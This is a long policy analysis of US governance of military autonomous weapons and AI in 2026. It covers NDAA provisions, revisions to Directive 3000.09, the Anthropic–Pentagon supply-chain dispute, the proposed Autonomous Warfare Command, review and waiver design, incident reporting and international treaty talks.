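Until now Congress has mostly asked for information. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a bill that would also write parts of the review into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Liang traces most of its language on autonomous weapons to a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee's bill also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

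| Subject | The committee's June text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control | How much judgment is "appropriate" |
| Review | The directive's existing process becomes law | Whether reviewers will have enough time and staff |
| Testing | The Pentagon's testing director ensures that systems work against an enemy who adapts | How the director would do so on a much smaller budget |
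| Records | Weapons keep data on how they selected targets, and a central repository holds reports of failures and near misses | Whether the public would see any of it |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate one | Whether AI may choose a nuclear weapon's targets |

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it would need Congress to abolish a review written into law. The committee's text would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. It would require human supervision of a weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves an official to decide what is practicable.

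The bill would require the defence secretary to ensure that every system is placed in one of two levels. An autonomous weapon would be in Level 2 if a failure posed a moderate or high risk to human life or safety. AI that is not a weapon would be in Level 2 if it used data protected by privacy or health law, or if its failure would severely affect its designated mission.

That second test is poorly suited to targeting software. A program that proposes targets would be in Level 2 only if its failure severely affected the mission, while a program that stores soldiers' medical records would be there automatically. If 98 of 100 proposed targets were sound and the other two were schools, an official might reasonably conclude that the mission had succeeded. The bill lists preventing civilian harm as one purpose of the levels, but its test for AI that is not a weapon omits it. Adding "or could contribute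 to the death of civilians" to the test would fix the problem.

AI agents would get separate rules. The Pentagon's chief information officer would have to issue binding security standards by 15 December 2027, covering which actions an agent may take, which data it may reach and what to do when it misbehaves. The military departments would follow with their own guidance by March 2028. That is 21 months after the committee voted, and the agents will change a great deal in that time. The delay is a good reason for Congress to name the official who must write the standards and leave the technical content to that official.

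A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff would change which weapons count as autonomous. It would include any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the current directive includes only weapons that both select and engage targets on their own. Under Schiff's definition, a missile that identifies a tank by itself could count as autonomous even if an operator had chosen that tank. This would leave fewer gaps in oversight, but it would send many familiar guided weapons to a small group of reviewers.

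The House Armed Services Committee's early draft listed two adjacent sections with different aims, one on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems and the other on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

### The texts of December 2026

The full Senate did not pass its committee's bill in the summer. The Congressional Research Service records that a vote on 14 July to limit debate on taking up the bill failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. Eight days later the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212.

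On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the committee's bill and the House bill. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) treated it as the final compromise, while Aviation Week's headline, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), was more cautious. As of 9 December, the text was still a proposal, which both chambers had to pass in the same form and send to the president.

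Some provisions on testing survived the negotiations. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House version released that day, keeps a section on an alternative testing pathway under the heading the Senate committee had used. Another section covers deputy directors for the Pentagon's testing office and the "availability of annual reports". The Pentagon had taken those reports off its website by July, so Congress may be trying to restore access to them.

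The survival of these sections doesn't show what will happen to the June rules on human judgment, incident records and nuclear launch, which negotiators could keep, weaken or drop. Those rules will not be American law unless they appear in the act the president signs.

Supporters of legislation will have a strong case even if the rules fail this year. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress in October to put robust safeguards into the bill. A safeguard in law survives a change of defence secretary. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year and could amend an outdated definition in the next one, despite the usual objection that statutes are hard to correct. Test methods change too quickly for annual amendment and should stay in guidance.

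### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic tried to set limits through the terms on which it supplied Claude. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to military use in general, and American forces used Claude with their targeting software in the Iran war.

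The Pentagon wanted no such exceptions. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth had ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Under that wording, the law rather than the supplier would limit what the military did with a model.

When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Officials ordinarily worry about this risk when an enemy could use a supplier to sabotage or spy on American systems. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached opposite results.

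In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

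Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Neither affects whether Claude is safe to use in a weapon. As far as the public knew in April, the Pentagon had not yet used a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

### Whether a supplier may set limits that policy does not

The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument against letting suppliers set the rules. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company for a bad decision about war. If each supplier wrote its own rules, an officer might have to remember which models may plan a strike and guess what each company means by "autonomous weapon". For example, if a base used a model to direct interceptors against incoming drones while an operator watched, Directive 3000.09 would probably exempt this from senior review, but a supplier might still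 forbid it.

A company could also enforce its limits in the middle of a battle. If it could change the model or switch it off, commanders would depend on the company's judgment when they had the least time to replace its product. This is the best argument for treating a supplier's control as a security risk, whatever the supplier's motives.

Anthropic's side can reply that a seller may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it cannot serve safely. A crane manufacturer that refuses to approve a fifteen-tonne load for a ten-tonne crane is not taking over the building site. The company that trained a model also knows things about its failures that no military lawyer can find in a manual. "Any lawful use" is a looser limit than it sounds, because a use can be lawful and still violate the Pentagon's own directive. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive whenever it likes, while a limit in a contract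 would stay in force until both parties agreed to change it.

The main issue in the dispute is whether a supplier sets its limit before the sale or enforces it afterwards. If a company declines in advance, the Pentagon can still buy from a competitor or build its own model, though with a delay and perhaps a worse product. But a company that can disable its model after the sale can stop an operation that elected officials have authorised. The Pentagon could prevent this without banning the supplier by insisting on a copy that the supplier cannot alter remotely.

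Model makers are among the few outsiders who can notice that a new use goes beyond what their product does well. If one company loses government business because of its stated limits, the next may keep quiet, a risk that the Pentagon's argument also leaves out. The California ruling offers companies some protection from such punishment, but an executive reading the appeals ruling might not want to rely on it.

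Companies that sell targeting software also have a strong incentive to blame errors on their customers, so their accounts are not neutral. After the Minab school strike, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for identifying flaws in the underlying data. A sensible arrangement would require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses and let them demand a review of any use they consider unsafe. It would not let them approve a weapon, exempt it from review or stop its use in battle.

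### When one command shapes and uses the weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing its first commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial capability. Ordinary combatant commands mostly use what the services give them, but Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army and Navy use to train and equip their forces.

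A different kind of sponsor had already gained power in the summer, when Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. Because the manager has to deliver the drones, someone else still needs to inspect them, although the headline described the role as new oversight. The manager could help inspectors by identifying drones and software that were bought under separate programmes but will work together as one autonomous weapon.

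The Senate committee's June bill offers the clearest picture of what a combined command might do. Liang described the committee as recommending that the Senate mandate one. The text says that the president "may" establish it, and the Senate Armed Services Committee itself described the bill as permitting the command. If the president did so, its commander would be responsible for:

- training forces and writing doctrine for robotic and autonomous systems
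- generating requirements for new systems, through a subordinate command
- using the systems in operations through other combatant commands
- acting as the principal authority for operational tests

Joining these tasks has advantages. If a drone's camera fails in fog, the soldiers who discover it could, within a day, tell the people writing the next requirement. Today the complaint might pass through a theatre command, a military service and a programme office before it reaches an engineer. The same headquarters could also collect failure reports from every unit and notice a pattern that no single unit would see.

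A commander who has to deliver drones by a deadline has a conflict of interest in deciding whether they work. Suppose the commander has promised to have 5,000 attack drones ready by October 2027, and trials in September show that they lose track of their targets whenever two radio channels fail together. To report the fault, the commander would have to admit that the command had failed at its main task, whereas an outside tester would not be responsible for the deadline. Many officers would report it anyway, but a system of review should not depend on their honesty.

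The military services already run most trials of their own weapons, so some self-testing is normal. The bill would go further by putting one person in charge of setting the requirement, using the drones in operations and judging their effectiveness. It would also label the resulting test reports "independent", though a report could hardly be independent if its author's own command had asked for the drones.

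As a safeguard, the bill would leave intact the testing director's oversight of programmes on that office's list. A large and expensive drone programme would probably be on it, but many small ones might not. The command could buy limited quantities for experiments and first use under contracts of up to $20 million each, enough for 2,000 drones at $10,000 apiece. The limit would not apply to purchases from a catalogue that a military department had already negotiated. A command could therefore acquire a large force of cheap drones without any one purchase seeming important enough for the director's attention.

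Congress might not set these terms. The November memo gives officials until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress, and states that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. Delegation would be faster, but it would not bring the $20 million limit or the annual reports that the Senate committee wanted. The testing director would keep the office's existing powers but would still have too few staff to use them.

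The command should be allowed to do everything on the list except decide whether its own weapons are effective enough to field. Its soldiers could help design trials and report faults, but that decision should belong to testers whose budgets and promotions the commander does not control. For the thousands of cheap drones below the director's threshold, those testers could examine a random sample of purchases every year.

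The Senate text would still exclude autonomous cyber capabilities from the command's responsibilities, just as Directive 3000.09 excludes them from its scope. An AI agent that attacks power stations would need a sponsor and a reviewer outside the command.

### Many who can demand a review, few who can waive one

No single person or organization is good at calling for reviews, setting their depth and granting exemptions, which suggests dividing these tasks. Under one such design, the sponsor, the commander, a military lawyer, a tester or the company that made the model could each demand a review. A standing panel would screen the demand and decide how deep the review should be. Only a named senior official could exempt the application, in writing and for a limited time.

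If several parties can each demand a review, reviewers might receive more demands than they can handle. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 new uses arise in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and each party flags half of the dangerous uses and a tenth of the harmless ones. If three parties judge independently, the chance that at least one flags a given dangerous use is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The chance that at least one flags a given harmless use is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent.

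| | One party can demand a review | Three parties can | Three parties can, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uses sent to full review | 5 | 8.75 | 7.9 |
| Harmless uses sent to full review | 9 | 24.4 | 4.9 |
| Full reviews | 14 | About 33 | About 13 |

The last column assumes that the panel dismisses 80 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of the valid ones. The panel has 33 demands to screen, but reviewers have slightly less work than when only one party could complain, and they see about 8 of the 10 dangerous uses instead of 5. The design depends on the screening, because without it the same reviewers would have more than twice as many applications to review.

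It also depends on the parties having different information. If the lawyer, the tester and the panel all read the same summary from the sponsor, and the summary omits the drone's autonomous mode, all three would probably miss it. Testers would need access to the software itself, and commanders would have to report how their troops actually use the drone.

The proposed process would handle the targeting example from the start of this section fairly well. An analyst who saw the officer asking the model for buildings to bomb could tell the command's lawyer, who would demand a review. The panel could suspend that use within a day while analysts kept using the model for summaries. Under the present directive, the lawyer could raise the same concern, but nobody would have a duty to test the model.

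Urgent cases are harder. Suppose enemy jamming defeats a unit's drones, and the unit asks to turn on an autonomous mode that nobody has reviewed and needs an answer within hours. The Deputy Secretary could grant a 72-hour waiver, limited to one area and one type of target, while testers began work. The department could name a substitute in advance in case the Deputy Secretary is unreachable. The substitute should not be the unit's own commander, who would then be approving a request from their own unit.

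Requiring two officials to agree on a waiver would prevent some unjustified waivers but also block some justified ones. Suppose each official grants 20 per cent of unjustified requests and 90 per cent of justified ones. If two officials decide independently and both must agree, they will grant only 4 per cent of unjustified requests but also only 81 per cent of justified ones. That trade-off is reasonable for a waiver that will last a year, but not for a unit under attack. One signature could therefore be enough for 72 hours, with a second needed to extend the waiver. Two officials who both answer to a defence secretary in a hurry will not be fully independent, so the second signature would prevent fewer unjustified waivers than these figures suggest.

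Some parties would misuse the right to demand a review. A drone manufacturer might use it to delay a competitor, so a company should be able to demand reviews only for uses of its own product. A military service might use it to delay a rival service's programme. Requiring each demand to describe a specific danger would make this harder, and the panel could publish within the department how many of each party's demands it dismissed.

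Fear is likely to be a bigger problem than malice, because a captain in the Autonomous Warfare Command who reports a fault in a drone the command favours may lose their career over it. The captain should be able to go to the testing office in confidence, without asking the commander first. If the panel dismisses the complaint, it should have to record its reasons, so that investigators can find them if the drone later kills the wrong people.

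A secretary could still get around these requirements by classifying more weapons as exempt, because those weapons would need no waiver and Congress would receive no notice. Congress could make sure it learns of these exemptions by extending the 30-day notice to cover them, with one line for each weapon giving the exemption claimed and the name of the official who accepted it.

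## How the rules themselves are revised

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so a defence secretary who dislikes a review requirement can rewrite it. The Pentagon needs the same power to keep the directive current. There are four common ways to decide when to revise the directive.

| Method | Strength | Typical failure | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision on fixed dates | Someone has to reread the rule even if nothing has gone wrong | Officials confirm the text without studying it, or miss the date | The old rule stays |
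| Revision after a set event | Work starts when there is a reason for it | Nobody reports the event, or people dispute that it happened | The old rule stays |
| Expiry unless renewed | Neglect has a visible cost | Officials renew the text in a hurry, or a safeguard disappears | The rule ends |
| Stable principles with a technical annex | Details can change in weeks while the principles stay predictable | Important decisions move into the annex, where fewer people notice them | Both stay |

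An incident, a new capability or an enemy's fielding of a weapon could trigger a revision of the rules, and the choice of trigger affects the likely result. Officials are under pressure to tighten the rules after an accident and to loosen them after an enemy fields something better. A new capability creates less pressure either way, but drafters have to describe it before it exists, which is also a difficulty with triggers for review.

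People also argue about whether the event that triggers a revision has happened. For example, a rule might call for revision once any country has used a drone that picks its own targets. Activists say armed forces have already used such drones in a few places, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The maker of the Kargu-2 denies that its drone picked its own targets in Libya. Officials who opposed revision could wait for proof, which might never come.

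The Pentagon can make forgotten renewals much less dangerous by putting expiry dates on exemptions and waivers but not on safeguards. When an exemption or waiver lapses, the weapons it covered go to senior review until somebody renews it, whereas a lapsed safeguard lets weapons escape review.

### Directive 3000.09 since 2012

The Department of Defense combined three of these methods in its original 2012 directive. It had to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. Otherwise the directive would expire on 21 November 2022. The Under Secretary for Policy also had to review the guidance beneath it "as necessary", although the directive assigned nobody to write that guidance. The directive named no event that would require anyone to reopen it.

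Certification is the weak part of this design, because an official can certify a text without changing or even questioning it. The 2017 update hardly changed the wording. The next version took effect on 25 January 2023, nine weeks after the original expiry date. The directive had not necessarily lapsed by then, because it would expire only if the Pentagon missed its five-year check.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, identifies several developments that the directive had to catch up with in 2023.

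| Development | Date | Time until the directive reflected it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain, begins its rapid rise | 2012 | About ten years |
| The Pentagon splits its acquisition office in two | 2018 | More than four years |
| The Pentagon adopts its AI ethical principles | February 2020 | Nearly three years |

The second delay is the most revealing because it had nothing to do with the difficulty of predicting technology. The head of the old acquisition office was one of the three officials who had to approve an autonomous weapon. After that office was split, the directive still named an approving official whose post no longer existed. The correction would have taken an afternoon, but nothing in the revision schedule prompted anyone to make it.

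Officials described the 2023 version as a clarification. Michael Horowitz told reporters that one aim was "clarifying the language to ensure a common understanding" inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense. *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023), a short notice on the legal site Lawfare, reported that the criteria for approving weapons had not changed.

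The 2012 text required approving officials to verify five points before development and six before fielding. The current text requires seven at each stage. Compliance with the AI principles is new at both stages, and before development officials must now also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

The Pentagon tightened some other rules too. In 2023 it began requiring a new senior review of substantially modified weapons, a requirement Scharre calls "particularly consequential". The directive now also requires technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

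The 2023 text loosened other requirements. Under the 2012 text, an exempt defensive weapon had to be located on or at the crewed platform or installation it protected, so people were close enough to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that defend such places remotely over a network. For weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, it omits the condition that the attack be sudden or massed. Horowitz was right that the basic structure survived, but "clarification" understates the revision because it changed which weapons need approval from top officials.

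*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that officials acknowledged the importance of updating the policy as AI matured. But the first page of the 2023 directive gives only an effective date, whereas the previous version also had an expiration date.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump replaced this loose schedule with a much tighter one in the memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026. He ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and have it reviewed every year after that, because AI capabilities were "rapidly evolving".

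The memorandum is about far more than one directive. It sets out four aims for AI in national security:

- adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment"
- adaptation of commercial and open-source models to military and intelligence work
- assurance that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable
- accountability of commanders and agency heads for lawful use

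Under the third aim, agencies must make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people see this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency head can make an exception for no more than a year at a time, so the Pentagon has to reconsider an exception for a software supplier more often than a waiver of the senior review, which has no end date.

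Trump ordered two companion documents for the same date: a classified annex and a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy was to include reporting requirements and replace the 2024 framework, which he rescinded. A month later, by 3 October, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI. Each agency head must also align related guidance with the memorandum and review it yearly.

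No public copy of the updated directive or the governance policy had appeared by early December 2026, so it is impossible to say whether the update exists or what it changed. The annex is secret, so the lack of a public copy is not evidence either way. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, but the deadline was still almost six weeks away.

The directive is more likely to have been delayed than to have been issued without being published. The Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release, and programme offices and contractors would find it hard to follow a text they could not circulate.

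The Pentagon can evidently produce policy quickly when its leaders press for it, so a general shortage of time does not explain such a delay very well. Its chief information officer signed the new guidance on AI-assisted software on 31 August, three days before the directive was due, Harper reported. The memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command came two months after Hegseth proposed the command, according to Vincent. But the directive requires agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which is harder to settle than when to appoint a commander.

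Missing the deadline has no automatic consequence. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Congress could withhold money until the update arrived, as the Senate committee proposed for other late reports.

### The delay under a yearly cycle

Suppose a new capability appears at a random point in the year. It might arrive the day before the annual review or the day after, so on average it waits half a year for officials to consider it. They then need time to write the new rule. If T is the time between reviews and D is the time that drafting takes:

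average delay = T ÷ 2 + D

With a yearly review and 90 days of drafting, the average delay between a new capability appearing and the rules being revised is nine months: six until the next review and three for drafting. The delay ranges from three months, if the capability appears just before a review, to fifteen, if it appears just after one.

| Time between reviews | Average wait for the review | Average wait for the new rule |
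|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60 months | 63 months |
| 5 years | 30 months | 33 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

Moving from a ten-year review cycle to a yearly one cuts the average wait for a review by four and a half years, but reviewing every six months instead of every year saves only another three months and doubles the number of reviews. With quarterly reviews, officials would finish one draft as the next review began, and programme offices would never have a settled text to work from. Once reviews are yearly, shortening the drafting is usually better than reviewing more often.

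The calculation also assumes that officials keep to the 90 days. If the update ordered in June takes six months or more, and later ones take as long, the average delay rises to at least a year.

AI companies work on a much shorter cycle. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, one company would release about 22 models in nine months. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of release, so troops could have a model for eight months, on average, before the rule accounted for what was new about it.

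This comparison overstates the problem. Most releases are somewhat better or cheaper versions of the previous model, so the directive's functional definitions can wait for the annual review. Test methods need to be in the annex, which can be revised faster, because a test that was hard for a model released in January may be useless by summer.

Event triggers can shorten the wait for the changes that matter most. If officials learned of a new capability within a month and took three months to respond, the delay would be about four months instead of nine. If the trigger worked for only half of new capabilities, and the rest waited for the annual review, the average delay would be about six and a half months. The two methods work well together because officials can use the annual review to address capabilities that nobody reported.

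### What an incident record must hold

An incident can trigger a revision only if someone records it in enough detail for rule-makers to judge whether the rule was at fault. A record such as "Drone hit wrong vehicle" is too brief for this.

| The record needs | What rule-makers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The software version and the mode in use | Whether officials had approved what the troops were using |
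| The target type, place, weather and any jamming | Whether the use fell outside the approval |
| What the system proposed or did, and the data behind it | Whether the fault lay in the software or in old intelligence |
| What the operator saw, and how long they had | Whether a person could realistically have stopped it |
| The outcome, and how anyone knows it | How much confidence to place in the report |
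| The review or exemption the system had received | Whether a trigger sent it to the wrong review, or to none |
| How many similar uses took place | Whether the failure rate has risen |

The last two entries are easy to leave out because an investigator looking for the cause of one accident may not need them, but someone revising the directive does. Ten wrong attacks by weapons that all used the same exemption suggest that the exemption is too broad, while ten spread across properly reviewed weapons suggest a problem with the tests.

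The White House's June memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss, including malfunctions and enemy attacks. This definition could have been a start, but the public text does not use the term again. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it.

The definition is also too narrow to serve as a trigger for revising targeting rules. If the targeting software used in the strike on the school in Minab worked as its makers intended, and staff wrongly believed that it checked the age of the intelligence, the strike involved no degraded performance or lost data. A better definition would cover any case in which AI contributed to harm, or nearly did, whether or not the AI malfunctioned. The Senate committee's proposed repository would also have included near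 misses.

Even a complete record of reported incidents is weak evidence if units report only some of their incidents. Suppose officials approved a munition that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, and they decide to reopen the rules if units report four or more such errors in 1,000 attacks. If the munition still performs as approved, there is only about a 2 per cent chance of four or more errors, so false alarms will be rare. If the true rate has risen to four in 1,000, there is about a 57 per cent chance that officials will reopen the rules. But if units report only half of their errors, that chance falls to about 14 per cent.

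The officials could lower the threshold to make up for missing reports, but only if they knew how many were missing. Collecting reports of near misses, such as when an operator stopped an attack on an ambulance at the last moment, would be more useful. Near misses are usually more common than deaths and can reveal the same fault earlier.

### Why people do not report

Secrecy makes incidents harder to report. A sergeant who sees a drone turn towards the wrong vehicle may not have clearance for the system that holds incident reports, and the engineer who could explain the fault may not have clearance for the operation. Each service might record the same fault in its own classified database without learning that another service had seen it. A central record would solve this only if its managers could also read reports from secret programmes.

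Secrecy also protects people from embarrassment. An officer can classify an incident report because it would show an enemy how to fool a drone, but classifying it also prevents a legislator from learning that the drone should not have been in service. The Pentagon could reduce the temptation to hide mistakes this way by publishing the number of incidents of each broad type and keeping the technical details secret.

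Fear of blame also discourages people from reporting errors. The person best placed to report an error is often the person who approved the attack, and an honest account might end their career. Their commander may fear that the unit will lose a system it likes if the error is reported. The company that supplied the system also has reason to keep quiet, because its next contract may depend on the system's record.

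American civil aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which neither licenses nor punishes them. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. A military version could promise not to use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, while still letting investigators prove misconduct from other sources.

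A promise of immunity for officers who report mistakes would need limits. Unlike a pilot, who usually shares the danger with the passengers, an officer who approves a strike does not share it with the people below. Nobody should gain immunity for a deliberate attack on civilians by reporting it first. But an officer who trusted a faulty AI recommendation is a different case, because the armed forces are more likely to find the fault if that officer is willing to talk.

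### Whether international rules can adapt

Changing a treaty takes much longer than changing an internal directive. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a change. Countries have held talks on lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026.

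The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

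Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law governs the technology.

The draft's wording was weakened overnight, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still said the parties would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold favours a treaty and was describing a closed meeting, so these details are less certain than the final text. His headline blames both countries, but by his account Russia held out on the last night, after both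 had weakened earlier drafts.

Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (carried by ABC News). The Swiss view is reasonable because the experts must now produce a text by a set date. But the parties could spend two years drafting it and then fail to agree on whether it is binding.

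The convention is a general framework with five protocols on particular weapons, so its parties can add a protocol without reopening the rest. This should make revision easy, but the consensus requirement removes most of the benefit, because any state that could block another change can also block a new protocol. Putting details in an annex helps only if the annex is easier to change than the treaty.

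The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its list of controlled chemicals through a simpler procedure than a treaty amendment. After the attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, they agreed to add Novichoks to the list. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which is slow compared with software development but fast for a treaty with more than 190 parties. The parties had already banned chemical weapons and only had to agree on which substances to list, whereas no such ban exists for autonomous weapons.

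General principles can last much longer without revision. Article 36 has no list of weapons to update, so it has applied to new weapons of every kind since 1977. Russia is right that the law of war covers attacks with autonomous weapons, but the treaty's supporters reply that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. A broad duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians does not determine how long a munition may search or whether it may target people at all. States have to settle those questions themselves and may reach very different answers.

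NATO has reached agreement more easily, although its members also decide by consensus. It adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024, after generative AI had become widely available. The revision kept the six principles of responsible use and called for shared arrangements for testing AI. Agreement was easier partly because the strategy leaves weapons reviews to each member. Allies can therefore update common standards every few years, but a member can still apply them loosely.

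Two leaders can make a statement even faster. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

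Without a text, it is hard to know what either side would have to change. An officer who launches a Harpy drone is involved in a military decision, even though the drone later chooses which radar to attack. If that involvement is enough, the statement permits everything that Directive 3000.09 permits. If "control" means that a person must be able to stop each attack, the statement would rule out some weapons that the directive allows. The statement may still be a useful basis for talks, but no weapons reviewer could apply it.

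### Rules that are easy to loosen

Any method that lets officials tighten a rule quickly also lets them loosen it quickly. This is a concern under the June memorandum because the yearly reviews must keep the directive consistent with all four of the memorandum's aims, including removing barriers to rapid deployment. A secretary who wanted fewer senior reviews could use each yearly review to widen the exemptions.

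EPIC saw the removal of guardrails, while Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the order to update military AI policies. They are mostly judging different things. Ordering a yearly review is sensible, but the result can still be bad if the people who carry it out want less scrutiny.

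A rule that is hard to change is not a reliable protection either, since keeping the 2012 text would have kept its gaps on modified weapons and on recording exemptions. It is better to make it difficult to loosen rules quietly or hastily and leave other changes easy.

Publishing the reasons for each revision would help with changes that are made quietly. In 2023 Scharre, who had left the government, went through the new directive line by line and pointed readers to a side-by-side comparison with the old one. The Pentagon could publish such a comparison itself and explain each change in a sentence or two. To justify the wider exemption for networked defence, it would have had to explain how anyone would shut down a malfunctioning weapon with no soldiers nearby. There may be a good way to do this, but describing the change as a "clarification" did not explain it.

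If officials decide after a yearly review that the directive needs no change, they should publish a dated note with their reasons. Without the note, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful review that found nothing from one that never took place, which makes the reviews easier to skip.

Some requirements should not be open to change through an ordinary update. In the 2012 directive, for instance, the waiver for urgent cases did not cover the legal review. A fuller list of fixed minimum requirements might be human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing before fielding, legal review and a written record of every exemption. The list would have to be in a statute to be secure, because a secretary can delete anything found only in a directive.

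Minimum requirements can be weakened without any change to their wording. A rule can still require "realistic testing" after its annex cuts the number of trials from 300 to 30. Congress could address this by requiring the testing director to certify that any change to the annex still meets the minimum, and to explain why. The certification would be more reliable if the director had enough staff to check.

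The Pentagon could also make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The Under Secretary for Policy might be able to tighten a rule immediately, for example by suspending an exemption after an accident. Widening an exemption would require published reasons and 60 days' notice to Congress. Under a yearly cycle, the notice period would raise the average delay for a looser rule from nine months to eleven.

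Because this arrangement tightens rules quickly and loosens them slowly, it will accumulate restrictions that better technology has made pointless. The two months of notice could also matter, since an exemption that protects an uncrewed ship from missiles may save the ship and the crews of other ships that depend on it. The slow procedure should therefore cover only changes to exemptions, waivers and minimum tests, so that an office can replace an obsolete camera test with a harder one without waiting for Congress.

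Some changes will also be hard to classify as tightening or loosening a rule. Replacing 300 test flights with 100,000 simulated ones might do either, depending on how good the simulator is. If officials disagree about such a change, they should use the slower procedure, since the old test remains available in the meantime.

Speed also causes ordinary mistakes. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had to reissue its counter-drone guidance as a "corrected copy" soon after releasing it. An error in a memo about approvals may only send a form to the wrong office, but one in an exemption could put an unreviewed weapon into service. Giving testers, lawyers and a few operational units two weeks to read a draft would catch many of these errors and add little to a nine-month delay. If a unit cannot wait that long, the Deputy Secretary can grant a waiver for that case and leave the rule unchanged for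 everyone else.
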